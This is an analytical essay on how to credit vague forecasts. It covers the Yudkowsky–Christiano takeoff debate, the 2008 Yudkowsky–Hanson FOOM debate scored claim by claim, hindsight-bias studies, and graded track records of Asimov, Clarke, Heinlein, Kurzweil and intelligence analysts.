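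How surprising AlphaGo's win was depends on when the forecast was made. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, and AlphaGo did so in 2016. But AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion before it played Lee Sedol. Readers of the dialogues found that shortly before the Lee Sedol match, two public forecasting sites had put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 65%, far above the 20% Yudkowsky remembered. He replied that he had meant superforecasters, and that the sites included everybody. If the readers' figures are the better guide, the win in March 2016 mainly surprised people who hadn't been following the news, although it still came well ahead of the earlier trend.

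Transformers are even harder to score. Yudkowsky suggested they were the secret ingredient behind AI's ability to predict text. Christiano thought they were barely visible on a graph of translation quality over time, though he had found large savings in compute when he checked the original paper. Yudkowsky answered that some earlier breakthroughs in training deep networks probably wouldn't show up on such a graph either, but nobody could reproduce modern results without them. Both could be right, because an invention can make little difference to the trend when it arrives and still be indispensable later. Their proposed bet on gains worth four times the compute would at least have required them to choose a measure.

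### Permitting an event and predicting it

In these exchanges Yudkowsky often said that his model "permits" something. A view permits an event if it gives the event a reasonable chance. But when the event happens, the view earns credit only if it gave the event a higher chance than the rival view did, though that chance may still have been low.

Somebody who gives jumps a higher chance scores worse when no jump happens, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. If they give a jump 30%, they can give only 70% to no jump. Christiano told Yudkowsky that citing isolated events wouldn't win him much if Christiano would have given them, say, 10%. He said Yudkowsky also had to explain how he could give such events more than 10% without losing too much on "the 90% of boring stuff".

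An invented example shows how much the cases without a jump matter. Suppose a gradualist gives a jump a 10% chance in each of ten independent fields, and a rival gives it 30%. On the logarithmic score used for the Olympiad bet, the rival gains log₂(0.3/0.1), or about 1.58 bits, on the gradualist for each field that jumps, and loses log₂(0.9/0.7), or about 0.36 bits, for each field that doesn't.

| Fields that jump, out of ten | Bits for the rival | Bits for the gradualist | Net credit |
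|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 bits to the gradualist |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 bits to the gradualist |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 bit to the rival |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 bits to the rival |

With two jumps, the full record slightly favors the rival. But an observer who remembers the two jumps and forgets the eight fields without jumps will give the rival 3.2 bits, almost twelve times what the full record supports. With one jump, the same observer will give the rival 1.6 bits, even though the full record favors the gradualist.

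Yudkowsky accepted this reasoning in his concession about EfficientZero, where he wrote that even if progress is jerky, it will look fairly slow almost all the time. Christiano would win "soft steady Bayes points" in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. So people should judge his view on many events over a long period. Under the invented odds, a single jump is slightly stronger evidence for his view than four quiet fields are against it.

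Christiano's answer holds against the claim that jumps are common, because a list of times something happened doesn't show how often it happens. But a forecaster can still earn credit for a single surprise if both sides gave probabilities beforehand, which is how Yudkowsky won his bit on the Olympiad. Without such probabilities, Yudkowsky's examples of past jumps show only that jumps are possible, which Christiano never denied.

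The same standard applies to Christiano. After EfficientZero, he said he should get some credit every time something looked boring to him, but only if Yudkowsky had given the boring result a lower probability. Yudkowsky never gave a number, so an observer can't tell how many bits his "Bayes point" was worth.

Yudkowsky could avoid the ten-field test by saying that AGI will be unlike other technologies, so progress in ordinary fields is weak evidence about it, but then AlphaGo and transformers are weak evidence too. Christiano pressed him on this when they discussed translation. Yudkowsky had said that people can overlook a good idea for arbitrarily long. Christiano asked why some overlooked idea would have perhaps a 50% chance of overturning steady progress in transformative AI, but less than a 10% chance in translation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed, and they moved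 on to human evolution.

### What would count against each view

Both men did name observations that would trouble them, including some beyond the markers that Yudkowsky listed for living in Christiano's world.

Christiano said he would be seriously challenged by "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded". For example, he would be "actually for real surprised" if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial to making learning robots work. He was betting against this because much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were already working on robots. A single such case anywhere close to transformative AI would falsify his view, and one a few orders of magnitude short of that would still be a serious challenge.

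Christiano expected AI to double the speed of AI research as a whole before it far surpassed people. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers, such as journal editors, always held the research back. Christiano said that in that case "I will have been wrong". He added that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up research and then suddenly changed their minds.

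In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano described a future in which, before takeoff was complete, investors put trillions of dollars into AI research and the industry's revenues were probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and immediately added that he hoped they could find something earlier to bet on. This future is the clearest example of something his view rules out before the end, though AI revenues are still far below that level.

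Evidence about the past could also count. Yudkowsky said that if human intelligence had come from steadily adding more of the same brain tissue for predictable returns, intelligence would be less dangerous than he thinks, and his view of takeoff would change. Christiano guessed that brain size was the main cause. He also believed that human brains are much better than other animals' at controlling a body. Learning otherwise, he said, would make the world look more like Yudkowsky's picture of it, but wouldn't by itself persuade him of a fast takeoff. Biologists could investigate both claims without waiting for AGI.

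Neither view is strictly unfalsifiable, but most of the decisive tests come late. The main exception is a surprise from an uncrowded field, which could happen in any year. Christiano said that to use it as a test, the two sides would have to quantify how crowded the field was and how big the application was. They never agreed on either number.

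## Who may claim credit for the 2008 debate?

In late 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky to name something they could bet on or stop saying that events kept surprising gradualists. Yudkowsky replied that, judged by how history had gone, "I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". He added that Christiano could start building "a track record like this" without a bet, by publishing bold predictions about the next five years.

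Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, denied that the 2008 debate gave Yudkowsky a forecasting track record at all. Jotto999, a pseudonymous Metaculus forecaster, compared him to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, never gives a date, and takes credit whenever the market falls. On this view, people who want credit as forecasters must meet four conditions:

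1. They register their forecasts before the event.
2. Their wording is clear enough that people agree afterwards whether the event happened.
3. They give probabilities, so that others can check whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.
4. They make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

The Olympiad bet meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. The 2008 debate meets the first, because both men wrote dated posts on a public blog, but does badly on the rest, because they gave hardly any probabilities and readers still disagree about what some of their claims meant.

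Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected that Yudkowsky had never said he had a great forecasting record. Jotto999 accepted this, crossed out "claimed" in the essay and wrote "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky's remark about Hanson was "just totally correct".

### A forecast about a forecast

An episode from the same spring shows what happens without these conditions. In April 2022 the median date on a Metaculus question about a weak form of AGI moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky mocked people who update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus would give a saner answer if asked what its own forecast would be in three years. A month later the date moved closer again by a similar amount. In the comments on Jotto999's essay, Yudkowsky claimed this as a successful advance prediction, because his question had implied that the date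 would move.

Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the date had stayed the same, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, though more likely everybody would have forgotten it.

A commenter called artifex thought the prediction would have earned little credit even if Yudkowsky had stated it plainly, because these forecast dates fluctuate. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the date on the site's general AI question would move five years closer at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years further away. Both happened, as the median went from mid-2036 in July 2022 to mid-2043 that September, and was early 2038 when artifex later checked. If ordinary forecasters give an event an 80% chance, someone certain of it can outscore them by only log₂(1/0.8), or about a third of a bit.

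The forecasters also had a better reason to change their dates than Yudkowsky acknowledged. The question required one system to do several unrelated tasks, and David Johnston, one of the forecasters, had doubted that anyone would bother to combine them. When DeepMind released Gato, which combined unrelated tasks in one system, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote

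Posts by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues fill most of a roughly 700-page book, which also includes later summaries and a 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky expected a local jump, in which one AI improves itself over weeks or hours until it is far more capable than anything else. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's picture to the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next ones possible over decades.

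In 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the book claim by claim, with quotations and page numbers. It judged each view by how much the 15 years after the debate would have surprised someone who believed it, and concluded that Hanson had done a little better. The last column below mostly follows those verdicts, with the question about small teams added.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
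|---|---|---|---|
| Is hand-built knowledge a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No, even if their designs match | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson, but disputed |
| Do one project's improvements help its rivals? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
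| Which matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms, by a long way | Computing power and stored knowledge | Hanson |
| How many big insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Big ones are rare, and progress needs thousands of small ones | Leans to Hanson |
| Can a good design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Could a small team's AI outgrow the world? | Yes | No | Leans to Hanson, but open |

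### The Cyc database

Yudkowsky's best result concerns Cyc, a database of facts that Douglas Lenat's team had been entering by hand since the 1980s. To record that Bob is an engineer, for example, they would link an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers, and a program could then reason from such links. In December 2008 Hanson praised the project in the post *I Heart Cyc*. He expected AI that could use Cyc "well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings". He also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that a program with the right mathematical design could reach human-level intelligence just by learning from raw data.

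Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc would keep a little arithmetic and logic, and he called the rest of Cyc "bogus".

Language models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary human writing and don't need Cyc. One reader had asked under Hanson's post whether anyone really imagined an AI skipping curated databases and going straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is roughly what happened. Cyc's own software was already using Cyc in 2008, but Hanson was talking about AI that would use the database to read and learn for itself, and nobody built that first.

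Zack M. Davis quoted both of Hanson's statements in the comments on Jotto999's essay and considered the first "pretty clearly falsified". By 2011 Hanson himself had conceded that Cyc might contain too little information or store it in the wrong form. Yudkowsky deserves credit, but we can't calculate how many bits because neither man gave a probability.

### Brain emulations and long timelines

A brain emulation is a detailed scan of a person's brain that runs as a program. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to arrive than hand-coded AI with human-level ability. Nobody has built either, but AI has advanced much further than emulation.

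Hanson's caution limits how much credit Yudkowsky can claim. If Hanson thought emulation was only slightly more likely than AI to come first, he gave AI a bit less than 50%. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain that AI would come first, the likelihood ratio in his favor would be only slightly more than two, or about one bit of evidence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also treats this as a small update.

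Christiano was much harsher about Hanson's timeline of around 300 years, and called the method behind it "crazy". Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human level in about 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, answered 5% for her subject, which at a constant rate implies 400 years from start to finish. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used, and it got nine right.

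It is less clear that Yudkowsky beat Hanson on timelines in the debate itself. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, and Yudkowsky summarized his own position as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". Kokotajlo remembered him at the "sooner than you think" end of opinion in those years. That may well be right, but it describes his general attitude rather than a forecast in the book.

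### Nine people or a trillion-dollar company

In the comments on Jotto999's essay, Christiano said the debate had been about whether a small group could "quickly explode to take over the world". By 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars, and he thought nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than in 2008. People were now mostly discussing whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion (his shorthand for the size of the whole world economy), which he called a different game.

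Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, replied that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3, and that the best nine of them might have moved 80% as fast. He thought small software teams often beat much larger ones, and that OpenAI had beaten DeepMind this way, though DeepMind already had hundreds of employees in 2016.

Christiano counted even fewer people, since he included only those who worked on each model. He estimated well under ten people for GPT-2 and probably under ten for GPT-3, depending on how one counts shared infrastructure. But neither system came close to taking over the world, and the projects were growing as they became more powerful. He admitted that the question was unsettled, but thought "it's clear which way the wind blows".

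Habryka also disputed the picture of a company growing to $300 trillion, arguing that an AI might kill nearly everyone with a cheap bioweapon and never appear to grow. Christiano answered that the comparison with world output was fair because Yudkowsky's 2008 claim had been about production. The AI was supposed to become so good at research that it could build more than the rest of the world combined.

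Ten months later Davis counted 290 people on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, some in jobs such as legal work. Habryka agreed that this was "definitely counterevidence". He said he had moved away from his hypothesis over the past year or so, though his view had also allowed for big teams. He still expected many small groups to stay within about a year of the best systems, and he thought AI coding tools might soon let a small team overtake a large company.

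The growth of AI companies fits Hanson's view better, but the question is still open. Yudkowsky's claim was about an event at the very end, and a small team with a much better AI could still, in principle, bring it about.

### Sharing and computing power

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have trouble exchanging knowledge. He thought that even if two systems had the same design, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language" after each had learned separately. Hanson expected AI to develop like other technologies, which start out in many forms and then settle on one.

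The designs did converge, mainly on transformers. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* therefore calls Hanson the clear winner, and notes that people routinely reuse parts of one network in another. They can also average the weights of two image generators that began as the same model and get a working model. But one commenter replied that exchanging knowledge directly between two language models seems "approximately impossible", and another pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch.

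Hanson has a stronger claim to credit on the spread of improvements. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text at any company that learns to build it. Yudkowsky had written that improvements would "definitely stay put" if AI projects went on using incompatible designs. His forecast didn't strictly cover converging designs, but he used it to argue that one AI would pull ahead of all the others, so he must have thought incompatible designs quite likely.

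Yudkowsky guessed that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". That describes AlexNet well, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. Its makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used for leading systems doubled about every six months.

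Yudkowsky later said that researchers needed so much hardware because of their own "cognitive limitations". He may be right, since nobody has shown that a 1996 desktop couldn't run a human-level mind. But somebody who believed him in 2008 would have put money into clever algorithms rather than graphics chips. One commenter defended him by noting that newer models sometimes match older ones ten times their size. That shows algorithms matter, but not that they matter far more than hardware, which was Yudkowsky's claim.

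The question about human knowledge is harder to score. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky counted this against Hanson. But language models depend on human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also cites AI players of the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 as systems that needed human examples, although OpenAI trained its Dota player mainly by having it play against itself.

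### Two overall verdicts

Christiano gave a split verdict in 2022. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on optimism about AI progress, where Hanson looked "unusually bad". He also thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good for favouring general methods over engineering for each separate task, while Hanson looked typical. He counted the small-team claim against Yudkowsky, along with the prediction that AI would pass quickly from mediocre to outstanding human performance. He thought this prediction was "faring poorly across domains" because AI was spending a long time between those two levels.

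Christiano denied that Yudkowsky had an unambiguous advantage, and Jotto999 added a link to that comment for readers who thought Yudkowsky did. Later in the same thread, however, Christiano said that Yudkowsky's 2008 view seemed better overall than Hanson's. A year later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* slightly favored Hanson.

Hanson's later comments mostly defend his position. He made a concession about Cyc, but he called AlphaGo Zero a very small piece of evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly without much human knowledge. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he still expected the great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought it would last roughly a decade and leave the economy doubling every few months or faster.

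### Judging a forecast after seeing the result

Both verdicts depend on someone imagining how surprised each man would have been. Davis warned that people can rationalize why their own view made events less surprising almost as easily as they can rationalize the view itself. Psychologists have studied a closely related problem, *hindsight bias*, which is the tendency to believe that one expected an outcome after learning what it was.

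Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read no outcome, and four other groups each read that a different result had occurred. Fischhoff asked everyone how likely each of the four results had been, given the facts in the account. Students who read no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. In a second experiment, he asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they didn't, and they still rated it too likely.

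In another study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, to estimate the chances of various events. When they later asked them to recall their estimates, most overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. With an effect of that size, about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the typical person who doesn't know it. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with almost 900 people and found the bias again.

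Going from 34% to 57% is a gain of log₂(57/34), or about 0.75 bits, which is most of what Yudkowsky won on the Olympiad. If an observer inflates both men's forecasts by the same factor, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so not every verdict on 2008 is off by that much. The ratio is distorted when the observer reconstructs one man's view generously from memory and holds the other to his exact words. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reduces this problem by working from quotations, but its author still has to decide what the quotations implied about events that neither man mentioned.

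Hanson had raised a similar worry in the debate. He argued that people can't reliably tell a theory that explains the past from one they have fitted to it, so they should prefer ideas that have already made successful predictions. He relied on ordinary economics, which led him to expect that AI designs would converge. Yudkowsky relied more on human evolution, including the comparison with chimpanzees, which led him to play down computing power.

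### Does blame need a lower standard than praise?

Soon after publishing the essay, Jotto999 shared one by Ben Garfinkel that criticised Yudkowsky's past predictions. Rob Bensinger accused Jotto999 of a double standard for refusing to count Yudkowsky's verbal successes because they weren't scored forecasts, then promoting a list of verbal failures that weren't scored either. Bensinger was willing to limit "track record" to scored forecasts if Jotto999 applied that rule to both successes and failures, but he thought it left out most of what people know about a thinker. Linus Pauling's discoveries in chemistry and his bad arguments for large doses of vitamin C are both evidence of his judgement, though he attached probabilities to neither.

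Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's examples weren't a track record, but thought it reasonable to point out a person's statements that look wrong if that person has no scored forecasts and suggests he has been anticipating events well. Otherwise, Jotto999 argued, no one could criticise a pundit who avoided giving numbers. Bensinger found this position "much more defensible" and wished the discussion had started there.

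Jotto999's answer works as a rebuttal because a few bad misses can show that somebody hasn't earned a reputation for foresight, though it takes much more evidence to earn one. But these misses can't show that Yudkowsky forecasts worse than other people, because Jotto999 chose them and nobody has searched other people's writing for similar misses. David Manheim, in a review of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky, since few people in his community have a significant forecasting record.

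Bensinger and Jotto999 also disagreed about how much scored forecasts would reveal. Bensinger guessed that a hundred predictions about AI benchmarks from each prominent person would supply 1 to 10% of the evidence needed to judge their thinking about AGI. Jotto999 replied to this kind of argument in the original essay, saying that people who forecast well three years ahead may be hopeless at forecasting 30 years ahead, but there is still more reason to trust them than people who haven't shown they can do either.

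### Choosing the claims, the opponent and the wording

A person can exaggerate their credit for the 2008 debate in several ways, and each has a different remedy.

Choosing the claims after seeing the results can bias the score. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* lists five claims as relatively easy to judge and gives Hanson three of them. Two of his three, on sharing knowledge and sharing improvements, are so similar that the author says one mirrors the other. Counting them as one makes the score two each. Christiano leaned toward Yudkowsky partly because he included Hanson's long timeline, which that list leaves out. A scorer can limit the problem by settling on one document and a rule for extracting claims before deciding who was right. The 2023 essay did settle on one document, but its author admits to skimming some passages that seemed irrelevant.

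Credit in bits is always measured against a particular opponent, so a forecaster can gain credit by choosing a weak one. If Yudkowsky is two bits ahead of Hanson and a third forecaster is three bits ahead on the same questions, Yudkowsky is one bit behind the third forecaster. Such forecasters did exist. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had predicted AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power, and Yudkowsky argued in the debate that their reasoning was wrong. Kokotajlo, who defended Yudkowsky's claim about Hanson, thought that forecasters who had used this method did "much better than Yudkowsky". Beating Hanson on Cyc also gives Yudkowsky no credit against Christiano, because Christiano expected large neural networks to go on improving.

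The last is to reword the claim. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He recalled arguing at the time that people design cars without having a special "Car Design Cortex", so a general system should be able to learn many skills. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" didn't find that argument. Yudkowsky did write that an AI as good as people at biology research would need a whole mind, capable of learning many other jobs. That claim is about how broad such an AI must be, and a simple network like GPT-3 could exist whether or not the claim is true.

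Hanson's supporters can make the same mistake. Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems would trade knowledge with one another. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concedes that they weren't doing so in 2023, but still awards the point to Hanson because people were exchanging parts of AI systems all the time.

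## How have other vague forecasts been scored?

Readers of the 2008 debate had to work out what Yudkowsky's and Hanson's loose remarks implied before they could judge who had been right. People scoring science-fiction writers, futurists and intelligence analysts have faced the same problem, often with hundreds of predictions and several graders. Hardly any of those forecasters would meet Jotto999's conditions for a track record. Their scores are still useful here, partly because different graders have given the same author very different scores.

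### Three science-fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky wanted to know how well reasonably thoughtful people predict technology decades ahead. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions, and he asked the consultancy Arb Research to check the predictions in their nonfiction. One reader objected that writers whose futures soon looked silly might never have become famous, so even this sample could overstate how accurate such people are.

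Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and spent about eight weeks extracting predictions and working with contractors to grade them. The graders marked each prediction right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). They also rated its difficulty from 1 (people already knew it) to 5 (no existing trend suggested it). Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky counted only predictions with horizons of at least 30 years.

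| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all | Hard predictions right, leaving out the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's forecasts looked quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so a grader who counts both predictions is bound to find one correct.

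Only 25 of the 458 predictions were hard, concerned technology alone and had a definite date. Of these, Asimov had five right, one wrong and four ambiguous. His score of 83% leaves out the ambiguous ones, and counting them as misses lowers it to 50%.

Karnofsky doesn't report how often Arb's graders agreed with one another, but Arb offered to pay readers who found mistakes, and they found some. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots. A reader who considered the prediction a complete miss complained, and Arb decided to change the grade to ambiguous.

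People had disagreed about Heinlein's accuracy long before this. In 1997 Justin Rye judged Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 laughably inaccurate. The novelist John C. Wright regraded them in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, using Rye's format, and called them, on the whole, "both bold and accurate".

### Five graders for Ray Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019, and he later judged that he had done very well. Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, checked the 2009 predictions by splitting them into 172 statements and having volunteers grade each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work, according to Armstrong's notes on the method, and each received the statements in a different random order. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013)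 also reports results from a separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points. Armstrong used *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) to recruit new volunteers to grade the 2019 predictions on the same five-point scale.

The programmer Dan Luu did his own grading in 2022, as part of a review of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

| Who graded | What they graded | Share right |
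|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 or 147 of his own predictions, in different counts | 94% or 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42%, including weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | The predictions for 2009 | 30%, including weakly true |
| 34 new volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | About 24%, including weakly true |
| Luu, alone | 59 predictions for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

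The lists differ, and 20-year predictions are harder than 10-year ones, but this doesn't explain a range from 94% to 7%. Much of the difference comes from the grading rules.

The rule for what counts as a single prediction can raise or lower a forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored one out of two for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, Armstrong would count four misses where Kurzweil might count one.

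Luu graded strictly by the wording. Kurzweil had predicted personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu gave the prediction no credit because only the last was true. Such strictness can lower a score considerably. Luu scored nine predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge at 50% as written, but thought the same predictions would deserve seven or eight out of nine for getting the general direction right.

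The score also depends on how the grades are combined. In the 2019 exercise, 12% of individual grades were "true". Luu averaged the grades for each statement and found that three of the 105 averages, or about 3%, rounded to "true". He considered the 12% figure meaningless, partly because graders could skip statements. This objection is weak for 2019, since 24 people graded every statement and supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 grades. Armstrong also found that removing the four graders who had jumped around between statements didn't change the results to two significant figures. Both percentages are correct, because a typical grader thought about one statement in eight was plainly true, but the graders seldom agreed on which ones.

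Armstrong measured how much the graders disagreed by taking the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone gave the same grade and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97, about what it would be if half the graders said "weakly true" and half said "weakly false". The graders all gave the same grade to only five statements, and they thought all five were false.

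*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a response to Luu's review, disagrees with his general method of judging track records. Luu complained that Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages and that Arb gave credit for statements saying only that something "may well" happen. Both choices do help the forecaster. But even if every ambiguous prediction counts as a miss, the three writers Arb assessed score between 28% and 40%, while the best of the futurists Luu could score got 10%. Arb's acceptance of vague predictions probably explains some of the remaining gap.

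### Easy predictions and the missing base rate

The economist Bryan Caplan, who took the other side of Yudkowsky's bet on the end of the world, reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He tends to wait for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bet against it, once at odds of 100 to 1. This takes good judgement, but a perfect score on safe bets doesn't show that he could predict a big change before it became obvious.

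Kurzweil's list contains safe predictions too. Of his predictions for 2019, the one graders rated most accurate was that there would still be a human underclass. Armstrong defended it, arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but it is hard to judge now how obvious the prediction was then.

Whether 42% is a good score depends on the *base rate*, the share of the same predictions that an informed person of the time would have expected to come true. Four hits out of ten would be remarkable if that person had given each prediction a 10% chance, but even seven would be disappointing if each had a 90% chance. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark and relies on his impression of how hard the predictions look. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, and commenters asked what success rate he would expect from chance.

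To find out, they suggested that Kurzweil could publish new predictions, non-experts could mark the ones they agreed with, and somebody could compare the two ten years later. One commenter had unintentionally done half of this experiment in high school by noting in the margins of the book which predictions seemed right.

Counting related predictions separately can also overstate the evidence they provide. One commenter imagined a forecaster making a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. Nearly all the predictions would succeed or fail together, so they would provide about as much evidence as one.

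A hit rate also doesn't measure whether forecasters knew how reliable they were. Reviewers judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95% confident, which would make them badly overconfident. Karnofsky thought nearly half was a respectable result for interesting long-range predictions, whatever confidence the authors had expressed.

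### Vague words and the excuses that follow

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions and collecting their answers as probabilities, instead of scoring what they had published. This meant nobody had to guess afterwards what an expert had meant. He collected at least ten thousand of these probabilities, about 57 countries over 14 years.

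Tetlock has often illustrated the danger of vague wording with a 1951 American intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Vague forecasts also leave out information that forecasters have. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics into categories like those expressed by words such as "likely". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

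Experts who turned out to be wrong gave Tetlock a fairly standard set of excuses:

- The conditions for the forecast never held.
- An outside shock intervened.
- The event nearly happened.
- It will still happen, only later.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to do better.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.

Some excuses are fair, and Christiano could use one for his forecast about Waymo, which depended on Tesla succeeding. But forecasters seldom scrutinize their successes in the same way. By 2020, for example, many workplaces held most of their meetings online, as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019. They did so because of a pandemic, and Armstrong had asked his graders to ignore such temporary changes.

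The claim that a failed prediction will come true later can at least be treated as a new forecast. One commenter on the 2019 results gave a 15% chance that Kurzweil was basically right but ten years early, and a 25% chance that he was right but expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. If the first is true, his 2019 predictions should mostly be true in 2029. If the second is true, they should mostly be true in 2039. Armstrong expected no such pattern, so a third round of grading could settle the disagreement.

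### Inferring the probability

The most careful attempt to score vague published forecasts comes from intelligence analysis. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues used a written rule to extract 237 forecasts from 14 documents on subjects such as Iran, Iraq and Sudan. At least three readers then estimated the probability that the document implied for each forecast, setting aside their own opinions. Separate graders, who hadn't seen the documents or the readers' estimates, researched whether each event had happened.

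The readers' estimates were fairly well correlated (about 0.7, where 1 is perfect), but their averages on the forecasts they read ranged from 62% to 71%. When two graders both reached a verdict on an event, they agreed 79% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was right about 88% of the time. Grading errors pull results toward 50%, so forecasts that came true 75% of the time would appear to come true about 69% of the time.

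The team could determine whether 187 of the forecasts came true, and 115 did. The forecasts were reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that events that seemed to be described as 80% likely happened roughly 80% of the time. The average gap between the inferred probabilities and the actual frequencies was 11 percentage points. The forecasts looked much worse at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The inferred probabilities averaged 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't. Lehner and colleagues think this is because analysts skip the obvious and write about what they expect to happen, so most of the inferred probabilities fell between 70% and 90%.

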